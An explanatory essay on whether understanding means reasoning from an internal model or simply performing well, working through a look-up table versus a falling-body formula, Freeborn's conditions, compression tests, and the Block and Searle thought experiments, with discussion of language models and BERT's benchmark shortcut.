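# Understanding as reasoning from an internal model, and how it differs from performing well

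## What is the difference between performing and understanding?

Philosophers often start from the everyday idea that someone who understands a thing sees how its parts fit together. Performing well means giving correct outputs or making successful choices on some range of tasks, by whatever means. In people the two usually go together, and teachers rely on this when they set exams. But a pupil can also memorize the answers, and a machine can do so on a far larger scale. One proposal is that such a pupil lacks an internal model, a structure inside a person or machine whose parts and relations correspond to those of the thing in question. On this proposal, understanding something means having a model of it and reasoning from that model. Rival views hold that understanding is nothing more than performing well on a wide enough range of tasks.

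### A table and a formula

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two imaginary computer programs. Each takes a time in seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a look-up table that pairs each time with a measured distance and has no rule connecting the entries. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. The percentages are invented, but the ordering is plausible because the formula ignores air resistance, which affects real measurements.

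In the 1640s the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli dropped eight-ounce clay balls from towers in Bologna and timed them with a pendulum that beat six times a second. Graney (2012) translated the results in *Doubting, Testing, and Confirming Galileo*. Suppose LOOK-UP contains five of Riccioli's measurements, and EQUATION uses 31.4 Roman feet per second squared for g. This is the modern value if Riccioli's foot was 0.312 metres long, as the height of one of the towers suggests. For a four-second fall, EQUATION then gives 0.5 × 31.4 × 16 = 251.2 feet.

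| Seconds | LOOK-UP (Roman feet) | EQUATION (Roman feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 60 | 62.8 |
| 2½ | no entry | 98.1 |
| 3 | 135 | 141.3 |
| 4 | 240 | 251.2 |
| 4⅓ | 280 | 294.8 |

If an examiner marks against Riccioli's own figures and allows a two per cent error, LOOK-UP passes on all five stored times and EQUATION fails on every one. But on the longest drop, EQUATION's time differs from Riccioli's by less than one beat of the pendulum, which Graney puts within Riccioli's stated margin of error. So LOOK-UP may get some of its marks by repeating Riccioli's mistakes.

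LOOK-UP has no entry for 2½ seconds, so it returns nothing. Riccioli's figure for that time, from a separate series of drops, is 90 feet. EQUATION overshoots it by about 9%, while the nearest entries in the table, 60 and 135, are off by a third or more. Here EQUATION generalizes, meaning that it succeeds on a case it did not learn from, while LOOK-UP does not.

A programmer could patch LOOK-UP by drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries. Halfway between 60 and 135 is 97.5, which is marginally better than EQUATION's answer. But the patched program is no longer just a table, because it now has a rule joining its entries, and that rule works badly outside the range of the data. Extending the last line to ten seconds gives 960 feet, whereas an object in a vacuum would fall 1,570. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats this as a matter of degree,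 with the memorized list at one end and a compact description of the regularity at the other.

EQUATION has blind spots of its own. Riccioli also dropped pairs of unequal balls from the same tower, and in the trial that *Beyond Galileo* (2012) translates, the heavier one landed after 23 beats of the pendulum and the lighter after 26. Weight does not appear in EQUATION's formula, so for any given time the program returns the same distance for both balls. (The translation's notes point out that a gap of three beats fits badly with figures elsewhere in Riccioli's book, so its size is doubtful.)

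The target is the thing to be understood, in this case falling bodies. EQUATION's formula is a crude internal model of that target. Its symbols stand for time, distance and gravity, it relates them roughly as nature does, and it yields facts that nobody entered. But the program can use the formula in only one way. It cannot state the formula, detect that it omits air resistance, or rearrange it to find how long a given fall takes. The program's model is inexplicit, meaning that it shapes what the system does but the system cannot state or examine it. Freeborn's human example is an athlete who reliably catches balls and so has, in effect, absorbed a model of their paths without any training in physics. An explicit model is one that a person can state, examine, correct and apply to new purposes. A student has one if she writes the formula down, rearranges it to t = √(2d/g), works out 4.2 seconds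 for the 280-foot drop and then adds a term for air resistance.

### Constitution and evidence

Chen and colleagues add two scientists who agree on all the facts about the programs. Dr Benchmark thinks scoring well on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and so concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of something inside the program, and prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance.

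The choice also matters in practice. Law graduates who score high on the bar exam get a licence to practise, mostly because people who score high also tend to have relevant experience and the ability to handle a new case. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. If the score constitutes legal understanding, GPT-4 had it and no further check is needed. If the score is evidence of understanding, its strength depends on what tends to accompany a high score in people, and somebody has to check whether the same is true of a machine.

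Dr Decode belongs to a family of model-based accounts, which define understanding as having the right internal structure. Freeborn's definition, which requires an agent to derive predictions from an adequate internal model, is one of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers another, which distinguishes three tiers of understanding and draws on research into the inner workings of language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) calls this kind of view internalism when it is applied to language, where understanding a sentence means retrieving the right internal representations in response to it.

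Ability-based accounts define understanding as the ability to do certain things, whatever the internal structure. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines it mathematically, in terms of answering questions within a chosen scope. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) defines "functional understanding" of a task as performing it at least as well as a human expert. Related older ideas include Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use, and the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation.

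Extra conditions can be added to either family. Some philosophers require a history of causal contact with the target, and LOOK-UP does fairly well on this condition because its entries came from real balls hitting pavement. Others require conscious experience.

A more careful member of the ability-based family than Dr Benchmark would count the ability to answer for times such as 2½ or ten seconds, and would conclude from ability alone that EQUATION is the program that understands. The two families can therefore agree about which program understands but disagree about why. To make their verdicts differ, philosophers have imagined performers that never run out of entries, such as Searle's man in a room following a Chinese rulebook and Block's machine with a stored reply to everything.

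### A model that does nothing, a score that misleads

Suppose a program stores EQUATION's formula in a file that it never opens, and answers every question from a table. The program contains the right structure, but it would be odd to say that it therefore understands. Chen and colleagues give a human example: a person whose brain encodes something corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. The natural fix is to require that the internal model produce the behaviour. They ask whether this reintroduces ability-based commitments. To some extent it surely does, but combining the two kinds of requirement doesn't make the account worse.

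Millière and Buckner (2026) stress in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that reading information off a system's internal activity shows only that the information is present. To show that the system relies on it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

Ability-based accounts also have a problem, because test scores can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a reading comprehension test in which each item gives a short argument and two statements, one of which fits the argument. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice is between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans. Researchers then noticed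 that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's score dropped to roughly that of random guessing.

An ability theorist can fairly reply that a further test of ability exposed BERT's weakness. On this view, the original score measured the wrong ability, and the remedy is a wider range of questions. But *Understanding Understanding* acknowledges that any scope worth caring about is too large to test in full, so examiners must sample questions and settle for probabilities. The paper adds that an answer with an explanation counts for more, because it in effect answers many similar questions at once. Even a perfect sample leaves open how to describe the ability. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, an examiner could credit it with understanding falling objects, or only medium-sized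 objects falling in a vacuum. Scores can also understate an ability when something unrelated to it lowers performance.

### Why neural networks raise the question

A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the output. During training, an algorithm runs the network on millions or billions of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. No programmer writes rules for the task. Language models are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous quantities of text. To make a chatbot, developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

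Everyone knows what is inside LOOK-UP and EQUATION because the inventors of the example decided it, but nobody decides what a network's weights will encode after training. If engineers trained a network on Riccioli's drops, its weights could encode a list, something close to the square law, or a mixture of the two, and its answers for the drop times it was trained on might look the same in all three cases.

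A network's size doesn't show whether it has only memorized its training examples. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on examples with random labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorizing them, since there was no pattern to find. Networks of the same design, trained on real labels, did well on new examples, so they had learned something more general even though they had room to memorize every training example. The training task shapes a network, but it doesn't show what the network has learned either. Millière and Buckner warn against arguing that because a language model learned by predicting the next word, predicting words is all it does.

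### How much of the dispute is about a word?

In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer cite this result as a sign of deep division in the field. The respondents may also have split because they meant different things by "understand".

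*Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, a post on the forum LessWrong about large language models (LLMs), separates four things people may mean when they say that a model understands something. The first is that the model's weights encode a representation of that thing. The second is that the weights encode a much more general reasoning ability, which can model that thing and many others. The other two are stronger. One adds to this general ability some grasp of the difference between the model's picture of the world and the world itself, and the other adds a capacity for the slow, explicit reasoning that people fall back on when nothing quicker works. The post's author says that these are unchecked guesses about what other people mean.

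Goldstein and Stanovsky reach a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about Z, a chatbot that passes every test anyone can devise but apparently has no experiences. Some readers will say that Z understands, and others will say that it cannot because it is not conscious. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about how Z performs.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about the meaning of an expression. He tests for this by banning the expression and asking the parties to say what they still disagree about. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. The onlookers agree on every movement and differ only over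 what "go round" means.

Without the word "understand", Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode would have very little left to disagree about. Both accept that one program stores and the other computes, and both know the scores and what happens at 2½ seconds. With neural networks, two researchers who avoided the word could still disagree about whether the network contains a structure that corresponds to the target, whether its output depends on that structure, how far its success extends beyond the training examples, and whether it can state and correct what it has learned. If they gave opposite answers to any of these questions, one of them would be wrong. Chalmers calls a dispute that is partly about words and partly about facts "partly verbal", which seems the right label here.

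The question of whether Z has experiences also remains after the ban, although there is no agreed way to measure experience. Careful definitions do not guarantee agreement. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the debate over meaning into five standard positions. They differ over whether to attribute meaning to language models themselves or to chatbots trained on feedback, and over whether that meaning lies in a word's links to other words in reasoning or in its link to things in the world.

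Chalmers also allows that a word can matter in its own right, when a law, a contract or people's attitudes depend on it. "Understand" is plausibly such a word, since people use it to decide how far to trust a machine that drives a car or diagnoses a disease. Chen and colleagues mention an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. Two regulators could read the same file on that system and reach opposite decisions if one equates understanding with test results and the other insists on the right internal model.

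## What conditions define understanding as reasoning from a model?

The idea that people think with internal models goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed it as a hypothesis about thought in general, not as a definition of understanding, but most of its parts appear in later definitions.

Craik broke reasoning into three steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will carry a train first translates the girders and the load into numbers or other symbols. She then derives further symbols from these by calculation or inference. Finally, she translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge or instructions for building it. She learns roughly what she would have learned by building the bridge and sending a train across, but much more cheaply.

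He thought that machines could do the same. His main example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to add together oscillations of different frequencies, so that the total rises and falls as the sea does at a given port. Suppose the Moon's pull moves the water at a port 2 metres above and below its average level every 12.42 hours, and the Sun's pull moves it 0.7 metres every 12 hours. (The periods are real and the heights invented.) High water stands 2.7 metres above average when the two oscillations are in step, but only 1.3 metres about a week later, when they oppose each other. Nobody has to enter this fortnightly cycle into the machine, because it follows from two wheels turning at slightly different speeds.

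Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". The model must work in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the time, but it need not look like the process, and Craik expected every model to break down somewhere. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, summarize the idea more loosely, as a model with the same relations between input and output as the thing it simulates. By that summary, a printed tide table would count as a model, because it gives the right height for every date it covers. It isn't a model on Craik's wording, because nothing in the table adds a lunar oscillation to a solar one.

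Craik hypothesized that brains contain machinery for modeling the world. In his account, the senses translate events into patterns of nervous activity, the patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles. An animal that carries a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives before it acts. Craik admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty.

More than 25 years later, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird independently developed another theory of mental models. To explain how people understand what they hear and read, he proposed that they build models whose structure matches the situation as far as possible. A listener who is told that A is left of B and B is right of C might picture the row A C B. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* uses this example and notes that C A B fits just as well, so a listener who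 builds only one row may draw a conclusion that does not follow.

Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe a more surprising error. People are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. When they are then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most conclude that she is looking at the TV. But the first sentence could be true because of what Mark is doing, in which case Jane may be kneeling by the fire without looking at the TV. On Johnson-Laird's theory, people's quick models represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. So a person can reason properly from a model and still reach a wrong conclusion because of what the model omits.

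### Four conditions

Craik did not set out how good a model has to be, or what its owner must do with it, before the owner understands something. Freeborn does. On his definition, a system understands a property of a target insofar as it meets four conditions:

1. The system contains a part that serves as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property systematically, without memorizing it.
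3. Bridge principles connect the elements of the model to elements of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

In his worked example, a physics student has a sample of barium-137m, an unstable form of barium. She uses the equation dN/dt = −λN, in which the number of nuclei, N, falls at a rate proportional to the number left. Half the remaining nuclei decay about every 2.55 minutes, so λ is about 0.27 per minute. If she starts with a million nuclei, the equation gives about 66,000 left after ten minutes.

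A model is adequate if it is good enough for its user's purpose. Radioactive decay is random, but an equation that ignores the randomness works well for a million nuclei because the randomness is barely noticeable. For ten nuclei, the same equation predicts that two-thirds of a nucleus will be left after ten minutes, which makes sense only as an average.

Bridge principles are the stable connections that make N stand for the number of nuclei and t for the time on the laboratory clock. The equation alone doesn't determine what the symbols stand for, since it describes charge leaking from a capacitor just as well. (Craik drew a similar parallel between an emptying pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur.) In a machine that recognizes animals in photographs, the bridge principles include the procedure that turns light into numbers and the rule that turns the highest output score into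 the answer "cat". Nobody has to interpret the numbers consciously, but Freeborn counts such procedures as part of the system only if they were in place beforehand, run automatically and belong to its normal operation. Otherwise an observer could pair the ticks of any clock with the distances a ball falls, and credit the clock with understanding gravity. By this standard, Kelvin's machine and a trained operator might together understand tides, but the machine alone does not, because an operator has to set it up for a particular port and read off the answer.

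The derivation condition also requires the system itself to perform the derivation. If researchers train a probe, a small program that reads a given fact off a neural network's internal activity, the probe's success does not count as a derivation by the network. One of Freeborn's own test cases is hard to judge by this requirement. He trained a small network on points in space until it had learned the shape of a ring doughnut, and separate software then extracted the learned surface and counted its holes. His main text includes this software in the system that understands that the doughnut has one hole, but a footnote describes the part that extracts the surface as the investigator's tool. If the footnote is right, the network on its own derives nothing about holes.

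For tracking without memorizing, Freeborn offers two tests. In his robustness test, an examiner changes features of the situation that should make no difference and checks that the prediction stays about the same:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

Here ω is a situation, π is a change that leaves the relevant structure alone, and p̂(S, ω) is the value that system S predicts for the property. For example, a cat recognizer should give the same answer when the lighting changes. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. LOOK-UP, the stored table of times and distances, passes on the times it contains because time is its only input. Its answer stays the same when the examiner repaints the ball or moves to another tower.

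### Counting bits

The other test compares lengths. Let L(D) be the number of bits (zeros and ones) that it takes to list some data D item by item. Now suppose that the sender transmits a hypothesis H first. The message then has two parts, the hypothesis itself and whatever else the receiver needs in order to reconstruct the data exactly. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if the two parts together are shorter than the list:

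L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D)

In an example with some invented figures for falling balls, the sender and receiver already share the list of times, so the sender needs to send only the distances. A whole number of feet between 0 and 511 takes 9 bits, so a plain list takes 9 bits per drop. The formula, with its value for g, takes 60 bits. Its predictions are not exact, so the sender adds a correction for each drop. Each correction takes 5 bits if it is between −16 and +15 feet, as it is for all of Riccioli's measurements. The look-up table needs no corrections, but the hypothesis itself must include every distance, at 9 bits each, plus 10 bits for the instruction to find the time and read off the entry.

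| Drops | Plain list | Look-up table: hypothesis + corrections | Formula: hypothesis + corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 55 + 0 = 55 | 60 + 25 = 85 |
| 15 | 135 | 145 + 0 = 145 | 60 + 75 = 135 |
| 100 | 900 | 910 + 0 = 910 | 60 + 500 = 560 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,010 + 0 = 9,010 | 60 + 5,000 = 5,060 |

The look-up table never gives a shorter description than the plain list, because it is the list plus an instruction. Describing the data with the formula takes more bits than the list for five drops, the same number for fifteen, and fewer beyond that. The formula itself stays at 60 bits however many drops there are, whereas the table grows by 9 bits with each one. Freeborn treats this kind of growth as the mark of memorizing.

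A more accurate formula can take more bits to write down. Suppose a version that includes air resistance takes 90 bits but cuts each correction to 2 bits. For 100 drops the total is 290 bits, about half the total for the simple formula. For five drops it is 100 bits, compared with 85 for the simple formula. The extra detail therefore reduces the total only when there are enough data.

The count should include every drop the formula covers, even those nobody has made yet. The five-drop row looks odd because it counts only five, and a student who applies the formula to those five surely understands them better than someone who has copied out the list.

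### When the wrong pattern compresses

Freeborn thinks compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a system can compress its data by finding the wrong regularity. For example, if half of 1,000 photographs show cows, nearly all standing on grass, listing which photographs show a cow takes 1,000 bits. The rule "if there is grass, there is a cow" might take 20 bits and get 980 photographs right, and listing the 20 exceptions takes about 140 more bits. The total of 160 bits is far below 1,000, but the rule will miss a cow on a beach. BERT's use of the word "not" to pick the right answer was a similar shortcut.

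For this reason, Freeborn requires the compressed regularity to hold in new data from the same target and under changes that should not matter. He describes a shortcut as compressing noise, which seems slightly inaccurate. The link between cows and grass is real and would probably hold in another thousand photographs from the same farms, but a rule that relies on it could fail if someone removed the grass and left the cow. To reject the rule for this, an examiner must first decide that the background is irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that such decisions depend on what one is interested in. The rule might be adequate for someone who only ever sorts photographs from those farms.

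### From Brahe to Gauss

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with the study of planetary orbits. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars and Venus and could predict where they would be next by extending his figures. Freeborn credits him with a very limited understanding. This is a little unfair to Brahe, who also had a geometrical scheme in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but had to accept the ellipse as a basic fact. Isaac Newton showed that the ellipse follows if the Sun's pull weakens as 1/r², where r is the distance from the Sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss's approach gives a reason for the 1/r². An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere of area 4πr² at distance r, so at twice the distance a patch of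 the same size receives a quarter as much.

The sequence mixes two kinds of progress. Kepler's ellipse replaced a long list with a short rule, as EQUATION does. Gauss's argument adds no predictions about Mars to those of Newton's law. It saves bits only if the count includes other things that spread from a point, such as lamplight or the force around an electric charge. Kepler had what Freeborn calls "structural understanding" of the ellipse, which is having a model whose relations match those of the target, but not "reductive understanding", which is being able to derive the property from something more basic.

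### Knowing an explanation and understanding it

Other philosophers start from explanations. Kareem Khalifa has argued that understanding why something happens is just knowing its correct explanation. Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, reports Khalifa's three conditions. A person must know that the explaining statements are true, that the event occurs, and that a particular link between the two is the correct explanatory link.

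Newman objects with a story about his four-year-old daughter. He imagines telling her that a plane's wing is curved on top and flat underneath, that this makes the air move at different speeds above and below, and that the slower air below presses harder. She knows the words, can memorize the sentences and believes them because she trusts him, but she stares blankly when he asks how a hang-glider or a helicopter stays up. His philosophy students see that more pressure from below means an upward push, and they recognize the same principle in a hang-glider. Only those who have studied enough physics can work out what happens if the wing area doubles.

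Newman places understanding at the level of philosophy students who infer why a cause has the effect it does. *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2013) represents beliefs as if–then rules. People who only know an explanation have all the rules, but in people who understand it, one rule also triggers the next.

His example there is the temperature of a gas, which he explains in 25 steps. A molecule of mass m bounces at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Each time it hits a given wall, its momentum changes by 2mv, and it returns to that wall every 2L/v seconds. It therefore delivers momentum to the wall at an average rate of 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L. By Newton's second law, this rate is the average force on the wall, and pressure is force divided by area. A student can copy out every line correctly without connecting the momentum to the force.

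Khalifa replies that people do need to draw inferences, but that ordinary deductive skill is enough and needs no special theory. He also says that full understanding takes rich, accurate and detailed beliefs about the explanation, and the daughter has only a few sentences. But if she memorized thousands more, about hang-gliders, helicopters and wings of every size, she could eventually answer any likely question from memory, like a look-up table. Khalifa would then have to either accept that she understands flight or add the condition Newman wants, about how her beliefs connect. Newman seems to have the better of the argument. His complaint also fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's more general point that a person can know one fact in isolation, while the things people try to understand tend to be complex and interconnected.

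Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, also rejects the more demanding view that understanding a phenomenon requires solving new problems about it. He says he knows what it means to add up the changes in momentum and energy in a region of the airflow but could not do the calculation, and he thinks it absurd to conclude that he understands nothing about flight. He draws on psychologists who separate comprehension, which is often automatic, from deliberate problem-solving. For example, when people read that a driver tossed a cigarette out the window and that the fire destroyed acres of forest, they supply the causal link without noticing. He also cites an experiment by Cain and colleagues in which children who had trouble comprehending stories were poor at inferences that combined the text with background knowledge, and worse memory did not explain this difficulty.

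The difference between following and solving is small, however. In 2012 Newman did not require people to apply a cause to new situations, but in 2013 he used the hang-glider example to distinguish those who understand from those who don't.

### What would happen if

James Woodward's theory of explanation suggests a further test, which is whether someone can answer "what if things had been different?" questions. His central thesis, according to the review of *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that the possibility of intervention is essential to causation and explanation. A good explanation lets people answer such what-if questions because it shows how the result would change if someone changed the things it depends on. Woodward's subject is explanation, but the philosopher Stephen Grimm makes a similar ability a condition of understanding.

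Newman's students could easily fail this test, even though they have connected every step of the explanation they heard. Asked what would happen if a plane turned upside down, they could reason that it would drop, because the curved top of the wing is what keeps it up. But stunt planes routinely fly upside down, many of them on wings with the same curve above and below. If Newman replies that he requires correct inferences and that this explanation is too simple to support them, then he should not have counted the students as understanding why planes fly.

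What-if questions also show a limit of Freeborn's conditions. A program could calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. It would have an adequate model, work for new poles, and derive the answer itself. But the pole's height does not depend on its shadow. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shading the ground does not change the pole. Freeborn deliberately sets this problem aside. He notes that a stronger, causal kind of understanding would require a model of P(p | do(X = x)), the probability of p when someone sets X to the value x, as well as P(p | X = x), the probability of p when someone merely observes that value. He intends his four conditions to define only a modest kind of understanding.

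### Compression and translation

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) explains understanding in terms of compression. It proposes that to understand something is to have a "representational kernel" and the ability to use it to generate the information one needs about the target. A short description such as the formula for falling bodies is a good kernel only for a student who can calculate with it. An earlier paper, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), linked understanding to the ability to manipulate things mentally. *Compressing Graphs* combines compression with the idea that understanding is holistic, and proposes that what a person understands is structured as a compressible graph, a network of points and connections.

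One proposal from an online forum equates understanding a system with building a mechanistic model of it, whether mathematical, physical or imagined, and running the model to see whether its output matches the real system's. On this view, training a neural network to predict a complex system does not give people an understanding of that system, because the network is itself too complicated to follow.

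*Understanding is translation* recommends asking whether someone can translate X into some Y and back, instead of whether they understand X. A programmer can translate a loop into the sequence of steps it produces, yet be surprised to learn that the simplest machine code for it needs two jump instructions. A child can translate numbers into apples but not "x > 5" into part of a number line. The question is useful for teachers, who can pick a Y that the class already knows. As a definition of understanding, though, it keeps the first and last of Craik's steps but drops the inference in the middle. In the post's own example, a bilingual person translates a Japanese sentence containing the word "integral" without knowing what an integral is.

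*Understanding your understanding* instead ranks understanding in levels. At level 0 a person has only labels, at level 1 a model that predicts, at level 2 a model connected to the rest of what they know, and at level 3 a model they could rediscover if they forgot it. A commenter applied this to the sound of a racing car. Someone at level 0 says "the Doppler effect". Someone at level 1 can calculate how the pitch changes. If the car moves at 40 metres per second and sound travels at 340, a 440-hertz engine note is heard at about 499 hertz as the car approaches (440 × 340/300) and about 394 hertz once it has passed (440 × 340/380). Someone at level 2 can add that the approaching car catches up with its own waves and so shortens them. Other commenters doubted that the levels form a single sequence, because a person may understand why the waves shorten without knowing the equation.

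### Four meanings of "reasoning from a model"

These definitions differ partly because "reasoning from a model" can mean at least four things. A delivery driver who once memorised a town's street plan but always follows his satnav contains a model of the town but does not use it. If an internal map produces his turns, but he uses it only to find the next address on his round, the model causes his behaviour. If he hears that a bridge has closed and works out which customers will get their parcels late, he is using the model for a question he did not acquire it for. If he can draw the map, notice that two streets he has drawn as parallel must in fact meet, and correct it, his model is explicit, meaning that he can state and examine it.

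Being able to state a model does not guarantee that it causes behaviour. Freeborn points out that a physicist can write down the equations for a ball's flight but is unlikely to use them when a ball comes towards her. Answering a new kind of question also takes more than applying a model to a new case of the same question. Freeborn's definition allows for this because it ties understanding to a particular property. EQUATION, which cannot rearrange its formula, can therefore meet the conditions for distance fallen but fail them for time taken.

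| Account | Contains a model | Model causes the answers | Handles new questions | Can state and examine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craik, on thought | Yes | Yes | Yes, by trying out alternatives | No |
| Freeborn | Yes | Yes | New cases of the same property | No |
| Wilkenfeld | Yes, a kernel | Yes | As far as the person needs | No |
| Newman | Yes | Yes, through inferences | Recognizing further examples | The explanation, not the inferences |
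| Khalifa | Beliefs about an explanation | No | No | Usually |
| What-if answers | Not in itself | Not in itself | Yes | No |
| Translation | No | No | Only between the chosen X and Y | No |

Khalifa's row has "usually" in the last column because people can normally say what they know about an explanation. Freeborn, by contrast, accepts tacit understanding, the kind its owner cannot express in symbols. His examples include chess grandmasters, who rely on recognizing patterns, and a colony of honeybees, which combines the directions from many dances although no single bee could do the calculation. It is therefore possible to meet one definition without meeting the other. A child who has memorized an explanation of flight and believes it comes close to meeting Khalifa's conditions, but has no model to derive anything from. A fielder who reliably catches balls meets Freeborn's conditions for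 the path of the ball, but may know no explanation of it.

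## Can correct choices be made without any model?

The look-up table for falling balls fails at 2½ seconds, where it has no entry. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a table without such gaps. Its programmers consider every hour-long conversation that a judge and a machine could type, and store all those in which the machine's side reads like an ordinary person's. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on.

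The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but it only matches strings of characters. Block concluded that it isn't intelligent and that intelligence therefore depends partly on the processing behind the behaviour, a view he called psychologism. Asking a wider range of questions exposed BERT, but it would not expose this machine, which has a reply to anything the judge can type within the hour. It has no replies after that, but a longer table would extend the limit, and human conversations are also finite.

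The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos a woman with poetry that someone else whispers to him. The man isn't really conversing with her, and neither is a machine that gives only the answers its programmers supplied. But a bystander who couldn't hear the whispering would have no reason to doubt that the man was conversing. The verdict therefore seems to depend on where the words come from, which is close to Block's argument.

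### The size of the table

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word strings, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so the machine doesn't need them all. If on average only ten words make sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ conversations remain. The machine also needs only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's words multiply the entries. If the judge supplies half the words, the table needs about 10⁵⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A conversation of 100 words can take less than a minute. An hour of talk runs to about 9,000 words, and on the same assumptions it needs 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ entries.

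This doesn't refute Block. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as nothing more than having the right abilities, and an imaginary case can be a counterexample to a definition even if nobody could build it. An ability theorist might fairly answer that people's intuitions about toasters and jukeboxes are a poor guide to an object vastly bigger than the universe.

The arithmetic does show that no actual machine that can sustain an hour's conversation works the way Block's does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, applies the point to machine learning. An infinite table could imitate an intelligent agent perfectly, but real systems have limited memory, so stored pairs of situations and responses will fail wherever the situations are too varied. Millière and Buckner likewise deny that language models are literally Block's machine.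 The models memorize some passages word for word, but they can memorize only so much, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

A system that isn't a table need not contain a model, though, as BERT's shortcut shows.

### A man with a rulebook

John Searle's Chinese Room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), uses a rulebook instead of the list in Block's machine. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese. He follows English instructions for matching characters by their shapes and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. In one of Searle's stories, a customer orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether the customer ate the hamburger, but the man in the room gives the right answer without knowing that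 the story is about food.

Searle argued against the claim that a computer could understand something just by running the right program. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man does everything the computer would do but understands no Chinese.

The systems reply holds that the man is only one part of a system, as a processor chip is one part of a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply answer that his head would then hold two systems that share very little. If someone asked him in English what the customer ate, he would have no idea, but if they asked in Chinese, he would write down the right answer. His report that he understands nothing would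 describe only the system that answers in English. It seems right that the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand, though this doesn't prove that the second system understands anything.

Whether the Chinese Room contains a model depends on what is in the rulebook. Searle had in mind programs by the computer scientist Roger Schank, which used "scripts" of what normally happens in a restaurant, where customers order, eat and pay. If the man's rules have him keep a record of who has ordered what and whether they have paid, he and the book together contain a crude internal model of a restaurant, but they don't if the book is Block's list. Searle's complaint that the characters mean nothing to the man in either case is about the link between a model and the world. So the Chinese Room doesn't show that correct answers can come from a system with no model,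 because the story leaves open whether the room has one.

### Running to catch a ball

Fielders are a real example and a better test. There is a way to catch a ball without calculating where it will land. If Freeborn is right that fielders have internalized a model of the ball's flight, they could also estimate its speed and direction as it leaves the bat, work out where it will land, and run there.

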